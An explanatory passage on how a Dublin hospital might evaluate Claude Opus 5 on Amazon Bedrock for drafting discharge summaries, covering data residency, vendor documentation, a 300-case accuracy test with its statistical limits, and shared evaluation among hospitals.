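Suppose a hospital in Dublin wants to use Claude Opus 5 through Amazon Bedrock to draft discharge summaries from patients' notes, with a doctor checking each summary. The hospital has to keep the data in Ireland. In August 2026, only one of Bedrock's two endpoints for Opus 5 allowed this, so the hospital needs to judge only that endpoint. It should confirm that the restriction still applies.

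Its notes might look like this:

| Question | What the documents provide | Evidence from others | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model make things up? | Anthropic: more right answers from memory than Opus 4.8, but also more wrong ones | UK AISI tested hacking and alignment, not medical summaries | Test on past cases |
| Does it notice mistakes in the notes? | Anthropic: it spotted every error in a test with faulty data or analysis code | None on medical notes | Plant errors in test cases |
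| Do the data stay in Ireland? | AWS: yes, at the chosen endpoint | An outsider can't test this | Put it in the contract |
| Are the platform's filters available? | AWS in August: not as a built-in feature at that endpoint | Not needed for a fact about the service | Ask AWS, or add filters and test them |
| How long will the model be available? | AWS in November: at least until July 24, 2027, but "N/A" on another line | Not needed for a fact about the service | Get the date in writing |

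The hospital shouldn't count the platforms' recommendations of Opus 5 as evidence of how well it writes medical summaries. Anthropic's C+ from the Future of Life Institute doesn't help much in judging the summaries either, though the grading sheets might help the hospital compare how suppliers handle serious incidents.

The questions about accuracy matter most for patients, and the hospital can't answer them from the documents. It could take 300 past cases, with permission, and have doctors and pharmacists compare the model's drafts with the notes. It might decide in advance that the model fails if it invents any drug, dose or allergy, however readable its drafts are, and set a separate limit for missing follow-up appointments. The doctors should also check some summaries that colleagues wrote without the model, to see whether the drafts are worse than what the hospital has now.

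A perfect result on 300 cases is less reassuring than it sounds. If the true rate of invented doses is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of roughly

*p* = 3 / *n*.

If none of 300 cases has an invented dose, the hospital can rule out rates above about 1%. But a 1% rate would still mean 200 invented doses in 20,000 summaries a year. The hospital would need about 3,000 clean cases to rule out rates above 0.1%.

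This may be too expensive for a small hospital, and it would be wasteful for every hospital to do it alone. Hospitals with the same endpoint, settings and system prompt could share the work and publish the results, as long as their notes are similar enough. They could also start by giving the model a narrower job, where software copies the medication list directly from the patient's record and the model writes only the account of the stay. They would still have to check that account for doses, since the model could mention one there.
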